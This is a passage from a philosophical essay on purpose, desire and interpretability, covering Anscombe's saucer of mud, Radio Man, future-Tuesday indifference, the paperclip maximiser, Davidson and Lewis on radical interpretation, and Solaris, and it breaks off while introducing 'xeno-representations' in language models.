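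This avoids reducing everything to survival, but makes it harder to say what the theory rules out. If the neighbour gave up doors and started collecting stamps, that would presumably also maintain their identity. Unless an observer can say in advance which activities would damage an identity, self-maintenance will fit almost any behaviour, much as a freely chosen utility function does. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactive work defines value and norms.

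Self-sacrifice is even harder to explain as self-maintenance. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Perhaps the self-maintaining system is the colony, and the bee is more like one of its cells. That is reasonable for bees, but it moves the purpose from the bee to the colony. It also does not explain why a parent would run into a burning house to save a child. The parent may be acting on the deepest part of their identity, but if they die, the act does not maintain that identity.

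In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) argues that agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life through many activities that fit together across the life cycle. A Pacific salmon's way of life includes swimming upstream to breed and then dying, so this account doesn't require the swim to help the salmon survive. But an observer would need to know a good deal about an unfamiliar organism's whole life to identify its way of life.

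### Machines with goals

Organisational accounts imply that no ordinary machine has a purpose of its own, however cleverly it acts. Barandiaran and Rama accept this. They agree that people can call an artefact goal-directed, but hold that its goals come from its designer or user.

Suppose two rescue robots search a collapsed building in exactly the same way. One makes its own spare parts and finds its own fuel, and would fall apart if it stopped doing so. The other relies on a repair crew. On the organisational view, the self-repairing robot might have purposes of its own, while the other would only serve ours. This difference is real, but it is a strange basis for deciding whether either robot is trying to find survivors, since a patient who depends on doctors and machines to stay alive can still be trying to write a letter.

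A defender can answer that the patient's habits and brain activity still sustain one another, even though the body needs help. This fits the 2009 definition, which does not limit agency to metabolism. But a machine could then also qualify through the organisation of its behaviour, even if it made none of its own replacement parts, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave that possibility open.

Nahas thinks philosophers have often made the opposite mistake, explaining organisms by analogy with artefacts. On Nahas's account, a thing has a function when it contributes to an agent's goal, so we must understand agents before we can understand what a corkscrew is for. This is persuasive for corkscrews, but it does not show that an artefact could never also become an agent.

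### Whether having ends gives a being interests

If a system has ends of its own, events can be good or bad for it. Barandiaran and colleagues say this of the simplest living things, which can fail to recover from a disturbance. A drought is bad for the tree itself, whereas rust on a gate is bad only for the gate's owner. Some philosophers conclude that a tree has interests that people should take into account, even if it feels nothing.

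The best-known argument for this comes from Paul Taylor, an American environmental philosopher (not the Taylor who criticised the cyberneticists). In 1986, he described every organism as a "teleological centre of life", a unified system of activities directed at its own preservation and well-being. An organism therefore has a good of its own, which people can promote or damage. Taylor thought that moral duties did not follow from this alone, so he added an outlook on which humans are members of the community of life like any others, and not superior to them. He excluded machines because their purposes come from the people who make them.

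Peter Singer objected that this language is only a metaphor when applied to plants. Because plants are not conscious, he argued, we might as well say that a river pursues its own good by striving to reach the sea, or that a guided missile's good is to blow itself up with its target. On organisational accounts, the comparison fails because reaching the sea does not maintain the river's organisation and exploding does not maintain the missile's. But these accounts don't address Singer's main point, since a plant may need water to go on living without it mattering to the plant whether it lives.

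Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that interests require at least simple desires and beliefs. On his view, we can say what a tree needs to flourish, but those needs give it no stake in flourishing. Taylor answered that something can be in a being's interest without the being taking an interest in it. For example, a vaccination is in a baby's interest, although the baby would object if it could. But the baby can suffer from the disease and will probably grow up to be glad of the vaccination, so the example does not show that a being with no experiences could have interests.

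The choice between history and organisation also affects which things would have interests. John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue that if a history of selection gives organisms a good of their own, it does the same for artefacts, because people select and copy the designs that work. A tin opener would then have interests, which hardly anybody believes. Organisational accounts exclude tin openers but may include companies. Closing a company can wrong its staff and creditors, but few people think it wrongs the company itself. Anyone who wants to protect trees on organisational grounds has to explain why a company's ends count for less, or accept that they count too.

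## Aims that make no sense to us

A tree's need for water and a company's need for customers are easy to understand. A neighbour who wants the street to have an even number of doors is harder to understand, because nobody can see what is good about it. All the aims of an unfamiliar organism might be like this. If some things cannot be wanted for their own sake, an observer who seems to have found an organism with such an aim must conclude that it really wants something else, or wants nothing.

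### The saucer of mud

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known argument for a limit of this kind in *Intention* (1957). She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it is used to request the agent's reason, rather than a cause such as a loud noise that made them jump. Her main example is a man working a pump. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping water, filling a house's supply, or poisoning the people who live there. Each answer describes the same action in a wider setting.

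Answers to the question "What for?" have to stop somewhere. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, gives the example of someone in line at an amusement park. They are waiting to buy a ticket, they want the ticket so that they can ride the roller coaster, and they want to ride it because it is fun. "Fun" is what Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation, a description of what someone sees as good about the thing they want, rather than a further thing they will do after the ride. Anyone who then asked what they wanted fun *for* would not have understood the answer. It still makes sense to ask what is fun about a roller coaster, but the answer would describe its appeal in more detail rather than give another purpose.

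Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud. His listener asks what for, and he replies that it isn't for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thinks the listener will try to find out in what way the mud seems desirable to him. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, suggests he might want a shabby centrepiece for his dining table. But he might reject every suggestion and say philosophers have taught him that anything can be an object of desire. Anscombe calls this reply "fair nonsense", in a passage quoted by Tenenbaum (2013) in *Guise of the Good*. In a similar example of hers, a man collects all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he has no particular reason. His words break no rule of language, but she says we cannot understand such a man.

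The limit still allows many aims, because Anscombe holds that good takes many forms and that nobody has to want any particular one. The agent's idea of what is good can be monstrous, as with a Nazi who thinks it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour killing Jews. She also accepts that people sometimes do things for no reason, such as doodling, but argues that if they always did, there would be no intentional action.

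*On Desiring the Desirable* (1981) points out that Anscombe allows the agent to be wrong about whether a thing has some desirable feature, but requires the feature to be a real form of good. The man could therefore want the mud because he wrongly believes it will cure his rheumatism, since health is a real good.

Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, doubts that the point where the questions stop marks anything so deep. He imagines wandering round a foreign town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. He has never asked himself what is good about breakfast. He could say that it is enjoyable or keeps him going through the morning, but neither was his reason for looking. Yet the search takes some planning, unlike a doodle. If "it's breakfast" counts as a desirability characterisation, lunch and tea will have to count too. Gosling suggests that health and pleasure may end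 the questions in the same way, because everybody is used to people wanting them. If so, wanting mud might puzzle us only because people seldom want it.

We can also stop asking about someone's aims too early. Gosling imagines a lover of good food who comes to believe that only healthy food is enjoyable. He buys a nut cutlet and explains that it is healthy. An observer who asked nothing more would take him for a hypochondriac. Even an aim that makes sense to us may not be the person's ultimate aim.

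### The man who turns on radios

The man's wish for mud may seem like nonsense partly because of how he describes it. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, points out that "I want a fish" usually means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank with a rod. We know what people usually do with fish, but not what they would do with a saucer of mud. If the man says he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, and that is why we find him weird. Lenman concludes that not knowing what someone wants is different from not seeing why anyone would want it.

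Tenenbaum accepts this point about the mud but notes that it does not apply to examples in which the strange desire is to do something. The most discussed of these comes from the American philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, for no further purpose. He does not want to listen to them, and does not care whether they are tuned to a station.

Radio Man could pass most behavioural tests for purpose. We can suppose he walks round a sofa to reach a radio, presses a button if there is no dial, and turns the dial the other way if somebody has reversed it. An observer would soon identify the outcome he brings about. Quinn thought something was still missing. The disposition explains why the man's hand goes to the dial, but it gives him no reason to turn it, because he sees nothing good about the radio being on. He might experience the movement as something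 that happens to him, like a hiccup. A thermostat also reliably brings about an outcome without seeing anything good in it.

Learning where a disposition came from does not make its aim intelligible. In Yao's example, someone who wants a drink tries to put a coin into a pencil sharpener because of past conditioning. The conditioning explains the behaviour, but Yao thinks knowing about it may strengthen our impression that the person is acting mechanically.

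If Radio Man looked forward to finding the next radio and was miserable when somebody stopped him reaching it, those feelings would be evidence of a purpose, because people don't long to do things they do without a purpose, such as hiccuping. But the feelings probably wouldn't be enough to make sense of him. Yao answers a similar suggestion by saying that learning how excited someone is about covering a roof with green books does little to make sense of them, which seems right.

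Lenman thinks the example misleads us by isolating a single desire. An ordinary person turns on a radio to hear music, expects to enjoy it, would regret a life without pleasure, and knows that other people tend to dislike the joyless. Lenman argues that our talk of reasons grows out of stable patterns of many desires like these. Radio Man's habit connects to nothing else in his life. The neighbour's aim of keeping the doors even is just as odd, but it shapes so much of the neighbour's life that it would be hard to dismiss as a twitch.

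### Wanting without seeing any good

Philosophers call the idea behind these examples the "guise of the good". Francesco Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* describes it as the view that people see everything they desire to do as good in some way, though not necessarily morally good. Its defenders usually present it as a claim about what desire is, not a generalisation about human beings, so if they are right, it also applies to aliens.

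Hume, by contrast, held that people use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but their passions set their ends. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If that preference is not contrary to reason, neither is wanting mud for its own sake.

Tenenbaum collects several cases in which people seem to want something without seeing any good in it. A losing squash player feels an urge to hit his opponent with his racket, although he sees no value in it. St Augustine wrote that he once stole a pear because it was forbidden. The philosopher David Velleman gave the example of Satan, who seems to want bad things because they are bad.

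Defenders of the guise of the good reply that what a person desires appears good to them, even if they don't believe it is. Two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Similarly, hitting the winner may look good for a moment to a losing player who knows it isn't. Satan is a harder case, but Anscombe would ask him what is good about something being bad, and he might have an answer.

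Tenenbaum thinks such examples lead to a stalemate. Velleman also argues more generally that the claim that every action aims at the good is false if "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, and true but empty if it means whatever an action aims at. The second problem is close to the triviality problem with utility functions, because an observer could always say that Radio Man thinks it good for radios to be on. Tenenbaum believes there is a middle position, in which the idea of the good restricts what people can aim at without specifying one aim for everybody.

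Velleman proposed that actions aim at conscious control of one's own behaviour. He meant this to explain how catching a falling cup on purpose differs from catching it by reflex. By this standard, Radio Man would be acting on purpose if he turned on a radio because he had decided to, even if he saw nothing good in doing so.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made a simpler objection in 1985. As Orsi reconstructs it in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams argued that thinking a thing good takes a step beyond wanting it. Calling something good usually implies that other people could recognise it as good, and calling it good *for me* implies that it serves my longer-term interests. Someone who reaches for a biscuit may have neither thought.

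Orsi finds a second argument in Williams. Suppose a violinist sees value in nothing except music. If wanting something always involved seeing value in it, the violinist could not want a biscuit, which is absurd.

A defender might answer that the biscuit is tasty and that tastiness is a modest form of good. Orsi considers various senses of "good", and of thinking something good, and argues that none of them answers Williams. "It's tasty" explains why someone wants a biscuit, but this may be because we know that people like tasty things, without anyone having to judge that tastiness is valuable.

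### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whose preferences are orderly but very strange. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a Tuesday. During a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the slightest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational, even if the man was consistent and had no facts wrong. He concluded that what people have reason to do cannot depend only on what they want.

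The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She calls people like him ideally coherent eccentrics because their values are bizarre but fit together perfectly. In her view, what matters to someone depends on the values they start from, so such a person need not be making any mistake. She imagines the eccentric's life in detail to see whether it still looks mad.

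*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell, 2009) describes the two versions of the man Street considers. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges a painful operation for Tuesday, then regrets it when Tuesday comes and tries to get out of it. He is almost like two people fighting over one body, so it is hard to say what *he* wants.

In the second version, he has the same attitude to Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays as on other days. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that his mind goes through a regular cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he still feels pain but stays calm and detached, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He is just as calm about that pain beforehand and afterwards, so it would be sensible for him to book all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

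Chappell objects that Street has made the man intelligible by changing what he cares about. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. So he may care about how bad an experience is for him rather than which day it falls on. A fair test needs a man who experiences pain the same way every day and disregards Tuesday's pain simply because it falls on a Tuesday.

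Chappell then asks Indy to choose whether a machine will give him moderate suffering on a Wednesday or intense suffering on a Tuesday. The machine will ensure that he fully experiences the Tuesday suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, as someone who is really indifferent would, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as ever.

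Chappell is right about Indy, who turns out to want to avoid suffering like everybody else. Street's method can show that a familiar aim lies behind strange behaviour, and an observer of an unfamiliar organism should look for one, though there may not always be one to find. But Chappell's objection concerns whether a man who is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays is rational, not whether he has a purpose. If he chose the intense suffering because it fell on a Tuesday, he would still be making a choice, and anyone who knew about his indifference could predict it.

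### What human beings can find attractive

Yao distinguishes the undesirable from what she calls the adesirable. Undesirable things are bad, but people can still want them. Someone who wants revenge may want something terrible, and we understand them well enough to condemn them. Adesirable things are those that do not attract humans at all, such as drinking cans of paint, endlessly counting blades of grass, or rubbing one's face along the north-east sides of buildings. These activities need not be wicked, but we cannot see what anyone would want from them.

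Some philosophers say that the guise of the good concerns only the form of desire, so that people must see what they want as good, but there is no limit on what they can see as good. Yao argues that this cannot explain why the man with the mud is unintelligible. Learning that he thinks having mud is good in itself does not help. Nor would it help to learn that he wants a twig to lean against his house, because we would then want to know what was good about that. The limit has to be substantive, applying to what he wants as well as to the form of his desire. He must be responding to something that a human being could plausibly find attractive.

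However, Yao denies that this must be something good. If someone wants a thing because it is shiny or huge, we understand at once, without supposing that they value shininess or hugeness. The same is true of more refined attractions. People can learn to tell real charm in conversation from flattery, and enjoy it more as they learn, while thinking that charm is not always valuable.

Control also doesn't explain why we understand some aims and not others. The man with the green books can work slowly and stop whenever he likes, but he still puzzles us. An artist who cannot stop painting to eat or sleep has much less control, yet we understand the artist better.

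Yao connects this kind of intelligibility with how people respond to one another. We may resent, blame or admire someone whose desires we understand. If we can't understand them, we tend to manage, treat or study the person, or keep our distance. Aristotle drew a similar distinction. He called some desires "bestial", such as the desire to pluck out hairs or eat earth, and said that such states are less serious than vice but more frightening.

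Yao's limit therefore applies to human agents, and she does not deny that other mental states can move people and explain what they do. If an unfamiliar organism's aims turned out to be adesirable, we would learn only what we already knew, that it was not a human agent. A dung beetle's ball of dung has no natural attraction for people, but nobody concludes that the beetle has no purpose in rolling it.

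The idea of the good can be extended to beetles. *All for the Good* (Oderberg, 2015) defines good as the fulfilment of a thing's natural appetites, which at least for living things means the tendencies that belong to their nature. Growth and health are good for a plant, avoiding pain is good for an animal that can feel it, and knowledge and friendship are good for people. A creature whose nature required mud could then want mud for a good reason. But, as with Bedau's appeal to value, an observer would first need to know what was good for the creature.

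### A machine that makes paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined, extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent could pursue any course of action if it had a strong enough standing desire to pursue it.

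The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a machine far cleverer than any human would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. On this view, we can imagine such a clever machine still pursuing paperclips, just as we can imagine a genius who is wrong only about evolution, but we should not expect to meet either. The argument assumes that there are objective truths about what is worth pursuing and that a sufficiently rational mind would act on them. The post gives Bostrom's thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true.

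One commenter replied that even if there are such truths, intelligence alone may not lead to them. Reasoning tends to make beliefs more coherent, but from most starting points it could lead to beliefs that are coherent and false. The man who ignores future Tuesdays may reason perfectly and still want something crazy. This seems a good reply, because someone can work out what will happen and still not care about the right things.

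It is less clear whether the machine would *want* paperclips in Anscombe's sense. If asked why it was digging up iron, it could answer that it needed the iron to make steel, the steel to make wire and the wire to make paperclips. These answers would connect its actions just as the pumping man's answers connect his. But if asked what the paperclips were for, it could only say that there would then be more paperclips. It could not say that they were useful, since it would go on making them even after nobody could use them. If it called paperclips good in themselves, we would understand its aim no better than if someone said the same about mud.

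On a strict reading of Anscombe, then, the machine does not want paperclips, because it has no desirability characterisation to offer. But *Intention* also discusses intention in animals, which cannot answer the question "Why?" We can usually answer for them, because we know what is good about a meal, but we cannot do this for the machine.

Bostrom's thesis does not depend on the word "want". Someone who refused to say that the machine wants anything would still have to predict that it would look for more iron when the first mine ran out. Everything the machine does is organised around its goal, so it is not much like Radio Man. It may be more like a creature Lenman imagines, whose only desire is to go on eating plankton. Lenman doubts that such a creature would ever form the idea of a reason. Williams thought that a being with only one desire might have no value in its life. The machine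 could therefore have a purpose even if nothing mattered to it.

Millgram says that a desirability characterisation stops a conversation, and that anyone who does not see why is not competent in our practice of trading explanations. Other beings might have a different practice. Among creatures who all cared about paperclips, "there would be more paperclips" might end the questions as naturally as "it's fun" does among people. A human visitor who said a ride was fun might have to explain to them what the fun was for.

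Anyone who accepts the strict part of Anscombe's view will reject this comparison, on the grounds that fun is a form of good and a growing number of paperclips is not. Even if that is true, it shows only that these creatures pursue something worthless, and a system can pursue an end that is not worth pursuing.

If there is a limit to what can count as a purpose, it probably depends on how an aim connects to the rest of what a system does, rather than on what the aim is. Radio Man's habit is a doubtful purpose because nothing else in his life depends on it. It would be even more doubtful that a creature had purposes if its desires changed completely from one moment to the next. Wanting mud, an even number of doors or paperclips is strange only because of what is wanted, and our failure to see the point is a limit on our sympathy. That limit still matters to an observer, because people usually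 guess what others want by asking what they themselves would want in the same position, and they would guess wrong about creatures with these aims.

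## Whether a purpose could be beyond human interpretation

An observer can state the goal of a paperclip machine, or of a neighbour who wants an even number of doors, without seeing any point in it. A more extreme possibility is a purpose that no human could state.

Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) imagines a planet covered by a single living ocean. Generations of scientists have catalogued the enormous shapes that rise out of it, called mimoids, symmetriads and asymmetriads. The ocean also seems to correct the planet's orbit around two suns, and human-like visitors, apparently made by the ocean, appear on the research station. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the ocean as an example of an intelligence that people can study without gaining access to its thinking. Its activity is regular enough to study systematically, but nobody can say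 what purpose most of it serves, if any.

### The argument from interpretation

Some views about the mind suggest that if nobody could ever interpret the ocean, it has no purpose for us to miss. The argument runs as follows:

1. A being with a purpose wants something and has beliefs about how to get it.
2. What a being believes and wants is whatever the best interpretation would ascribe to it.
3. Nobody can interpret a being without the principle of charity, which means assuming that its beliefs are largely true and its desires largely sensible.
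4. A being that we could never interpret, even charitably, therefore gives us no ground for crediting it with beliefs or desires.
5. So it gives us no ground for crediting it with a purpose.

The third step and much of the reasoning behind the fourth come from Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). His essay is about language, not purpose. He wanted to refute the idea that two groups might organise their experience with such different concepts that neither could translate what the other said.

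Davidson first considers a quick argument that there can be no evidence of an untranslatable language, because any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity in our own language is also evidence that the activity is not speech. He believes the conclusion but finds the argument unsatisfactory, since it does little more than make translatability into a familiar language part of the definition of a language.

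He therefore considers two other possible marks of a language. The first is that it organises the world. But you can organise a wardrobe only by arranging the things in it, and a language that arranges shoes and shirts must have ways of picking them out, which we could translate. The second is that it fits the evidence. A set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

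Davidson replies that we do not understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language should yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The last three words translate the German, so someone who cannot translate a language cannot state such a theory for it. This shows that we need translation to say which sentences of a language are true, but it is less clear that we need it to understand the suggestion that some of them are true. For example, someone can sensibly wonder whether an inscription that nobody can read is accurate.

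Davidson uses the principle of charity when he discusses languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast. Your friend may have mistaken one for the other, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

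You can settle this because you already understand nearly everything else your friend says. Davidson's interpreter starts out knowing only which sentences a speaker accepts as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this starting point to his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator with only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings to go on. The interpreter cannot work out what the sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and cannot work out what the speaker believes without knowing what the sentences mean. The interpreter must therefore begin by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, and match each sentence with the circumstances in which the speaker accepts it. Mistakes make sense only against this background of agreement. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge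 that someone's beliefs or concepts were radically different from ours.

### From language to purpose

Davidson links beliefs to speech because assertions involve finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intentionally present themselves as believing it. Davidson thinks we could hardly attribute such complex attitudes to a speaker whose words we could not translate.

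A falcon chasing a pigeon does not need such complex attitudes. According to *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006), Davidson argued elsewhere that creatures without language have no thoughts at all. If that is right, and purposes require beliefs, the falcon has no purpose. Few people will accept this, and anyone who thinks the falcon has a purpose must reject one of the two claims. The ocean might then also have a purpose without speaking, and perhaps without believing anything.

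We also have to extend charity from beliefs to desires. Davidson mentions in passing that a fuller theory would consider what speakers wish were true or intend to make true, and *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) connects interpretation with decision theory, the study of how choices depend on beliefs and desires. But charity about desires seems easier to do without. An interpreter who thought the paperclip machine was wrong about nearly everything, including where iron comes from, could make no sense of its digging. An interpreter who takes its beliefs about iron, steel and wire to be true can easily credit it with a pointless desire, because those beliefs explain how the digging serves that desire.

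The largest gap in the argument is that having no ground to credit the ocean with a purpose does not show that it has none. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, reads one of Davidson's two lines of argument as the claim that nobody could ever verify that a being had a radically alien conceptual scheme. That alone would not show that no such beings exist. To conclude that the ocean has no purpose, we need a strong form of the second premise, on which having a purpose is nothing more than being interpretable as having one. Dennett's intentional stance comes close to this view.

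Wang also objects that Davidson refutes only one idea of a conceptual scheme, derived from Quine, which identifies a scheme with a language and the sentences its speakers hold true. This matters for the ocean, which might sort things in a very alien way without holding any sentence true.

### Karl and others like him

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis imagines trying to get to know a man called Karl. The interpreter knows all the physical facts about Karl, but not what he believes, wants or means. Lewis is less interested in how anyone could find these things out than in how the physical facts determine them.

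The essay relies on two main principles for ascribing beliefs and desires. The first is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so if his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea. The second, Lewis's version of charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life.

Lewis thought that beliefs and desires were real inner states that cause behaviour. Elliott shows in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis rejected the view many readers attribute to him, that Karl's beliefs and desires are simply whichever ones make best sense of his behaviour and evidence. For Lewis, an inner state is a desire for fame because of what usually causes it, and what it usually causes, in beings of Karl's kind. Karl might therefore want fame even if nobody could tell this from Karl alone, because he is in a state that has those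 usual causes and effects in other people.

Elliott also points out that Lewis did not want to make Karl as rational as possible. Lewis's standard comes from folk psychology, people's everyday understanding of one another, and ordinary people know that nobody is perfectly rational. An interpreter who found an excellent reason for everything Karl did would be misinterpreting him.

These corrections change what Lewis's theory implies about the ocean. If none of the ocean's inner states played a role like that of a desire, it would have no desires, but because of how it works, not because anyone had failed to interpret it. Alternatively, it might have such a state in a pattern too large for any scientist to trace, in which case it would want something without anyone ever knowing.

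Lewis's theory may even allow desires that nobody could put into words. Elliott suggests that the contents of beliefs and desires help us keep track of what inner states do, much as numbers help us keep track of how temperatures relate to one another. Lewis's most basic way of assigning contents gives probabilities and values to possible worlds (complete ways things might be) rather than to sentences. Such an assignment could be far too complicated for anyone to express.

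But Lewis also thought that some contents were poor candidates for anyone's desire. One of his examples is a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. According to Elliott, such restrictions mainly help to choose between interpretations that fit the causal facts equally well. An extremely odd desire could therefore still be the right one to ascribe if no simpler one fitted those facts.

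Solaris is hard for Lewis for a different reason. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he says he had stated the problem too individualistically, though this would have been right if Karl had been unique. The ocean is unique, so scientists cannot discover what one of its states usually does in other oceans, and they have less evidence than Karl's interpreter.

### Interpretable by whom

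Several objections to the argument from interpretation depend on who counts as "we" in the claim that *we* could never interpret the being. Thomas Nagel raised one of them in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes Nagel's example of people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never grasp some things that other adults understand. These people would be wrong to conclude that nothing exists beyond what they can conceive. Nagel then imagines beings as far above us as we are above the people in his example. We could be making the same mistake about those beings' thoughts, and presumably about their purposes.

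Edward replies that Nagel explains only why it is natural to believe in things we could never conceive, and does not answer Davidson's reasons for his view, such as his appeal to Tarski. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. The complaint is fair, but given Nagel's example, anyone who thinks humans can understand everything that can be understood still has to argue for it.

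Edward also argues that Davidson can accept that some things are beyond us. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the other side could force checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board. The child knows every word and every rule but cannot follow the explanation, and perhaps never will. So a truth can be expressible in a person's language but beyond their understanding. Superior beings might likewise describe their purposes in English sentences that no human could follow.

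The child can still tell that the winning player was trying to win, even though the plan is too hard to understand. Much of what the ocean does might likewise have a simple aim behind a plan that no human can follow.

Mantykoski describes a dilemma that the British philosopher Timothy Williamson presented to Davidson in 1987. If every truth must be expressible in a language that humans could understand, then either truth depends on human abilities, or anyone who speaks a language could in principle know everything. Williamson imagines superintelligent Martians whose thoughts we can't grasp, just as cats can't grasp thoughts about complex numbers. The Martians speak English and tell us that only their duller expressions have English equivalents.

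Mantykoski defends Davidson in two ways. If the Martians speak a language, we could learn it in principle. English already contains terms such as "Hausdorff space", which many English speakers may never be able to understand, and it could adopt Martian words in the same way. People differ in intelligence, but on this view every speaker is equally a rational being. If the Martians' way of communicating is as far beyond language as language is beyond a cat, Mantykoski calls it a "superlanguage" and denies that it is a language.

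Neither reply helps someone who wants to show that an uninterpretable being has no purpose. In the first reply, "in principle" has to ignore the limits of human brains, so a being counts as interpretable if some sufficiently clever interpreter could understand it. The failure of human scientists to understand the ocean is then weak evidence that it is uninterpretable. The second reply reserves the word "language" for what humans can learn, but the Martians would still be doing something we could not understand, presumably for reasons.

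A similar dilemma applies to purposes. If a purpose must be interpretable by humans, the ocean's purposes depend on the abilities of a species it may never have met. If a purpose need only be interpretable by some possible being, the requirement may well be true, but no human observer can use it to rule anything out.

Davidson considers whether other interpreters might help us. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians really were translating, and that if they told us so, we would start to doubt our own translation of what they said. This seems too suspicious. If the Saturnians had been right about thousands of other things, and regularly told us what the Plutonians would do next, we would have good reason to believe that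 the Plutonians had plans, even if we could never understand them.

### Whether choices reveal beliefs and desires

The second premise assumes that interpretation can determine what a being believes and wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that it can't, at least if the interpreter relies on existing decision theory. Davidson and Lewis both drew on Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which people prefer some pieces of news to others. A theorem shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, an interpreter can represent those preferences with probabilities, which stand for beliefs, and utilities, which stand for desires.

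But more than one set of probabilities and utilities usually works. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example is a woman called Karla, who considers two pieces of news. One is that it will snow in London in December and her career will go well. The other is the same except that the snow falls in Copenhagen. Suppose that a utility of 0 means the news is no better than learning nothing:

| Interpretation | News | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
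|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | London | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| First | Copenhagen | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Second | London | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second | Copenhagen | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Karla prefers the London news on both interpretations. With suitable numbers for the other possibilities, the two interpretations also agree about all her other preferences, because in Jeffrey's theory preferences reveal only the products in the last column. But she thinks the Copenhagen news is more likely on the first interpretation, and the London news on the second. If there is a fact about which news she thinks is more likely, her preferences cannot reveal it.

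Davidson's method has a further problem. His interpreter needs to know which sentences Karla holds true before applying charity. If she holds a sentence true when she gives it a probability above one half, she holds the London sentence true on the second interpretation but not on the first, so the interpreter has no fixed set of sentences to apply charity to.

Other decision theories avoid this problem but introduce others. Leonard Savage's requires people to have preferences about acts that lead to the same result whatever happens. Even a weakened version needs an act with the same result whether or not a meteorite has wiped out humanity, and ordinary people can have beliefs without considering such an act. Richard Bradley's theory adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if dinner is beef,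 there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla two meals and see which she takes, but her choice will not reveal which conditional she prefers.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider the prospects for a successful decision theory bleak, but they do not claim to have shown that every possible one will fail. Elliott replies that Lewis's account never required preferences alone to determine beliefs. An interpreter can also use Karla's evidence, ordinary standards of reasonableness, and how her inner states work. If she has studied the weather records for both cities, those records may favour one interpretation.

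Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter would first have to know how Karla understood the records. On Elliott's reading, Lewis's interpreter works out her experiences, beliefs and desires together, so the interpreter doesn't have to know any of them first. This defends Lewis's theory well but helps little with Solaris. The scientists don't know what counts as evidence for the ocean, and they would have to use human standards of reasonableness.

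The example of Karla is also a problem for the argument from interpretation. If she really does think one piece of news more likely, and no interpretation can determine which, then there is more to having beliefs than the best interpretation can supply, and the second premise is false. But Karla wants things on both interpretations, so failing to find a unique one is no reason to deny that she has purposes.

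### States that researchers could find but not name

A scientist studying the ocean might do better to give up translating it and investigate how it works. Pierucci and colleagues propose this approach for large language models. They suggest that a model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, and H is the subset that people can adequately interpret, the xeno-representations are whatever is left:

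X = M \ H.

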